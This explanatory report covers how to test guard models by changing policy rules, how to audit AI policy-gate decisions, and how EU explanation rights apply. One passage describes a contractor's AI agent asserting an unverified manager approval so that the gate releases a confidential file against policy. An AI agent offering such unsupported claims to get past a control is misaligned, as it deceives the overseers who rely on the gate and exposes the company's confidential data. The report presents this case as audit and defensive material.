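Changing the name, which the justification doesn't cite, exposes the model that uses only the name, but not the one that uses both the name and the policy. The second model still refuses, because either reason is enough. The tester has to change the sender or the rule to see that this model refuses even when the policy no longer gives it a reason to. Changing the sender and the name together then identifies the name as the other reason.

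J2 alone implies that the policy will keep blocking the file as long as r5, f3 and f4 remain. The policy will permit the file without one of them only if there is no other justification for blocking it. A tester who forgets to remove J1 and J3 could wrongly conclude that a model is ignoring the policy.

Changing the rules can reveal failures that don't show up in a model's ordinary accuracy. *LPG* (2026) reports a test of guard models on content that violated a written policy. The researchers deleted only the violated rule, so the correct answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, switched in only 36%, although it had the highest accuracy of the three with the full policy. When it didn't switch, its verdict can't have depended on the deleted rule, which a justification would have cited. Just reordering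 the rules also reduced DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

A tester can also add an arbitrary rule, such as one that blocks all files on Tuesdays. Training alone might lead a model to refuse contractors' requests for confidential files, but it is unlikely to have taught the model to block files on Tuesdays. If the model follows the new rule, it is at least reading the policy.

The result depends on how the tester changes a fact. In Pawar and colleagues' study, replacing a client's details with a very different value changed the models' choices more often than replacing them with "unknown", and small changes had the least effect. A missing value can itself influence a decision, so for Case A it is better to make the sender an employee than to delete the sender's status. The tester should change the status everywhere it appears, including the e-mail signature, to avoid giving the model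 contradictory evidence.

Nobody can test every uncited fact, but sensible ones to try include the file's name, the sender's name or nationality, the tone of the request and any claim that an expert or manager has already decided. The tester may find others in the model's own explanation. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the tester should run each version several times and compare refusal rates, as Matton and colleagues did with the nursing candidates.

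To test sufficiency, the tester keeps r5, f3 and f4 and varies everything else at random. If the model refuses every one of 300 such requests, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1%. That figure applies only to requests like those in the sample. If none of the 300 included a manager's plea for urgency, the test provides no evidence about how the model responds to one.

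If the model fails these tests, J2 still proves that the policy required the refusal. The company can write "our policy blocks confidential files from contractors", but not "the system refused your file because you are a contractor".

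## Auditing a decision record

Months after the refusal, an auditor should be able to confirm J2 without relying on the company's word. By then the company may have rewritten r5, hired the contractor and declassified the file, so the record must preserve everything the justification depends on as it stood at the time of the refusal.

### What the record contains

The table shows a record for Case A, with invented details. The request arrived on Tuesday, 1 December 2026.

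| Part of the record | Entry for Case A |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Version 12, in force since 3 November, with a hash of the text and the formal rules |
| Statements and sources | r5 in formal notation, with its sentence from section 4.2: "Contractors may not send confidential files." The same for every other rule |
| How rules combine | Any blocking rule prevails |
| Facts and their origin | f3: staff database, 14:02. f4: records database, 14:02. f1: a language model's reading of the file. The same for f2, f5 and f6 |
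| Decision | Blocked by the policy gate at 14:02; r1, r3 and r5 matched |
| Justification | J2 = {r5, f3, f4} |
| Reasoner | Name, version and the order in which it tested the statements |
| Other justifications | Search complete: J1 and J3 also hold |
| Not translated | The sender's remark that the client was waiting |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and any edit to the file changes the code. If the company deposits the policy's hash with an outsider, it can't quietly replace the policy later.

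The policy version number in a decision record has to identify a fixed text. AWS attaches the policy version to every supporting rule in its Automated Reasoning findings. Numbered versions can't change, but customers can also deploy an editable draft. If a record points to the draft, an auditor may find different rules from those the system used.

The record needs all six facts, although J2 cites only two, because nobody can look for J1 or J3 without the other four facts. The entry on other justifications should show whether the search for them was completed, ran out of time or was never run.

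### Six checks

An auditor can check the record in this order:

| Check | What it establishes | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The cited rules belong to the policy in force | The company applied the right policy | r5 first appears in version 13 |
| 2. The cited facts were true at the time | The reasons fit the case | The sender had become an employee in November |
| 3. The justification entails the decision | The cited statements are enough | They could all be true of a file that the policy permits |
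| 4. The justification is minimal | Every cited statement is needed | The refusal still follows without one of them |
| 5. The formal rules match the text | The company's own policy supports the decision | The text has an exception that r5 lacks |
| 6. The decision came from the component that the record describes | The justification is about the program that acted | A language model refused before the request reached the gate |

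For J2, the auditor first finds r5 in version 12 and confirms that the hash matches. The auditor should also check that the gate had loaded version 12, because a gate can keep using old rules after the company publishes new ones.

The auditor needs historical evidence to check the facts. The staff database may now list the sender as an employee, but that does not show what it listed on 1 December. The auditor therefore needs the database's change history or a copy of the entry that the gate read.

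The two logical checks take four calls to the reasoner for J2, one for entailment and one for each member, and six for J1. J2 needs all three of its members. Without r5, no cited rule forbids the transfer. Without f3, the sender could be an employee, and without f4, the file could be public. If the record had added to J2 the fact that it was Tuesday, the refusal would still be correct, but the reader would wrongly think it depended on the day.

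A person then compares r5 with section 4.2 and the sentences around it. If the next sentence is "This does not apply if a manager has approved the transfer", r5 is wrong, even though J2 passed both logical checks. Every record under version 12 uses the same r5, so the auditor needs to make this comparison only once per version. Permissions take more reading, because d2 states that the policy contains no other grounds for blocking, and the auditor has to read the whole policy to confirm that.

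The gate's log shows that the gate blocked the request and that r5 matched. If a language model had made the decision, a log would show only the refusal, and the auditor would have to test how the model responds when the facts and rules change.

A program can compare versions and run the two logical checks on every record overnight, leaving people free to trace doubtful facts and read the policy.

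### A fact from the agent's own claim

Suppose the policy contains r5′, which lets a contractor send a confidential file if a manager has approved the transfer. A contractor's AI agent asks to send a confidential invoice to an approved domain and adds, "The manager has signed this off." The gate accepts this remark as f7 and permits the transfer.

The justification has five members: d1, d2 (now referring to r5′), d3, the approved domain and f7. All the rules belong to the current version and match the text. One call confirms that the permission follows, and five more confirm that every member is needed. The log shows that the gate made the decision.

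Only the check on facts fails. The origin of f7 is "agent's message, 10:15", and the company's approval system has no entry for this transfer. The auditor replaces f7 with n, the fact that no manager has approved, and runs the policy again. Now r5′, n and the facts about the contractor and the confidential file entail a refusal, so the company released the file against its policy.

The manager might say they did approve the transfer, by telephone at ten o'clock. In that case f7 was true and the permission was correct, but the gate still had no acceptable evidence for f7. The auditor should report both findings, since the same weakness will let through a transfer that nobody approved. The auditor can find every decision that relied on the agent's word by searching for other facts with the same origin.

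A fact's recorded origin can also be misleading. If f7's origin were listed as "approval system" but the agent could type entries into that system, f7 would still be the agent's claim. The auditor therefore has to trace important facts back to the person or system that first supplied them.

### Proof certificates

The two logical checks depend on a reasoner, and reasoners can have bugs. To guard against these, an auditor can repeat the checks with a different reasoner or use a *proof certificate*, a file that records the reasoner's answer in enough detail for a much simpler program to verify it.

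The certificate for J2's entailment has one step, which applies r5 to f3 and f4 and concludes that the policy blocks the request. The certificate for J1 needs three steps. The checking program confirms that each premise is either in the justification or the conclusion of an earlier step, and that each step follows an approved inference rule. It doesn't have to search, so it can be short enough for an auditor to read or even write. SAT solvers can produce similar files, which derive a contradiction through a long series of small steps.

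Minimality needs a different kind of evidence, because the auditor has to see that the refusal does *not* follow from the smaller sets. A counterexample for each member is enough:

| Statement removed | Situation in which the others are true and the policy permits the file |
|---|---|
| r5 | A contractor sends a confidential file at a company with no rule against it |
| f3 | An employee sends a confidential file |
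| f4 | A contractor sends a file that is not confidential |

With one short proof and three counterexamples, the auditor can verify J2 without trusting the reasoner at all.

The scenario that AWS supplies with a VALID result doesn't prove that the claim must be true, because it shows only one situation in which the claim is true. An auditor can independently confirm the result by giving the supporting rules and the translated premises to another SMT solver.

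Proofs can also cover a whole policy. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) expresses rules for coding agents in Lean, which makes it possible to prove, for example, that the policy prevents network access after an agent reads a sensitive file. Lean's small kernel checks the proofs, but the protection still depends on the operating system and on the software that works out what each command does.

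A certificate covers only the logic. The false approval in the previous example would have had a perfectly good one.

### Audits across many decisions

A company can mislead or mistreat people even if every record passes all six checks. An auditor can find three such problems only by comparing many decisions.

A company can give true reasons but choose them selectively. To check for this, the auditor, not the company, has to draw a random sample of refusals. The auditor then computes all the justifications for each refusal and compares them with the ones the company gave. Suppose r3 belongs to a justification in 60 of 200 refusals, but the company cited it in only four. If the company has published a ranking of reasons, any departure from it is an error. Without a ranking, the low figure is suspicious but proves little. If the company gave the wrong reason in 2% of refusals, a random sample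 of 149 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one of those refusals.

A gate that follows fixed rules makes the same decision whenever it receives the same facts. If two records have identical facts and the same policy version but different decisions, either something is missing from the records or another component intervened.

More often, the inconsistency will be in the facts. Suppose a language model decides which files are confidential and applies the label more readily when the sender has a foreign name. Each refusal may look correct, because the file does contain sensitive material. The evidence is in similar files that the model didn't label and the gate released, so an auditor who samples only refusals will miss it. The auditor should also sample permissions and compare the labels on similar files. The auditor can then test the cause with a replay, giving the model the same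 file several times and changing only the sender's name. Managers' approvals need a similar comparison, since managers may waive r5′ for some contractors and not for others who make similar requests.

If r3 has blocked nothing for a year, perhaps nobody tried to send a password, or the scanner may be broken, or the translation may have omitted the rule. In a gate that stops at the first match, an earlier rule may also always apply before r3. An auditor can't tell which explanation is correct from any individual record.

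The auditor can count how often each rule's conditions were met and then send test requests for the rules with a count of zero. For r3, the test could be a dummy file with a fake password, addressed to an unapproved domain. It is best to write these tests from the policy's text, because tests based on the formal rules can't reveal a rule that the translator left out. The auditor can also replay old requests with facts that the gate didn't have, such as classifications from a database it couldn't read. If a permission turns into a refusal, the gate allowed the original request because it lacked those facts.

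All these methods work only if every request has a record. The auditor can test this by comparing the gate's records with the log of the tool that sends the files. If the tool sent 10,000 files and the gate's records show 9,940 permitted transfers, at least 60 transfers bypassed the gate or are missing their records.

### European rights to explanation

European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the GDPR permits such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). A refusal of housing or credit could easily qualify, but the blocked file in Case A probably wouldn't.

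The leading case on explanations is C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, the information the firm gave the customer suggested that her credit was very good. The firm had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

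The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. For this kind of profiling, a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the customer received a different assessment from the one that led to the refusal, the firm has to explain how it produced the one actually used.

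The Court also held that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't make a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure. A decision record suits this procedure because a court can examine the full policy while the person receives a shorter explanation.

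Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, with one category excepted. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions with human involvement.

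#### Has the date of Article 86 moved?

Article 86 of the AI Act has not formally been postponed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which gives the amended text on dates, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions.

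The right may have little practical effect yet. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. A person the company refused could reply that Annex III already lists the high-risk systems and that lawmakers did not change Article 86.

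For high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules apply, the amended Article 111 generally binds operators to the Act only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, Article 111 could exempt many current systems from Article 86 for years. The GDPR right doesn't depend on any of these dates, so a company has reason to prepare explanations now.

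Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that this exception covers credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already requires an explanation of the assessment and its logic. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for their decision.

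#### What a justification would satisfy

The table applies the requirements to a justification such as J2, assuming that the decision is one the law covers.

| Requirement | Does a justification satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The principles actually applied (GDPR) | Yes, if a gate decided and its log confirms the rule; not if a reasoner found the justification after a model had decided |
| Which personal data the system used, and how (GDPR) | Only in part |
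| A concise and intelligible explanation (GDPR) | Probably, in plain language; the full record would be too long |
| The effect of different personal data (one option under the GDPR) | No; this needs a contrastive explanation |
| The AI system's role in the procedure (Article 86) | No |
| The main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Probably, if the company also gives any other important reasons |

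A justification can omit personal data that the gate used, because it contains only enough facts to prove the decision. J1 includes the invoice and the domain but nothing about the sender, although a gate that evaluates every rule also used the sender's status as a contractor when it applied r5. The explanation should therefore list all the personal data that the gate used, including any that the chosen justification omits.

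A company can use other parts of the record to explain the AI system's role. For example, it could state that a language model identified the file as an invoice, a database supplied the sender's status, and a program applied the rules without human review.

A justification also can't show that a rule is lawful. J2 would be just as valid if r5 were illegal. Górski argues that technical explanations often fail to help consumers and that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification. When a decision affects someone's rights, the company should add the rule's legal basis to the justification.

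The explanation should also warn against conclusions it doesn't support. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a bank that tells a 32-year-old applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. Saving the money takes her two years, and by then the bank's model may treat her differently because of her age. The researchers propose that the provider state which changes would leave the advice valid and which might not, which they suggest could help companies comply with the AI Act.

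For a policy gate, such a statement can be exact. The company could tell the contractor in Case A that the gate will permit the file once its domain is approved and it is no longer confidential, whatever else about the request changes. The company should add that this holds only under version 12 of the policy.
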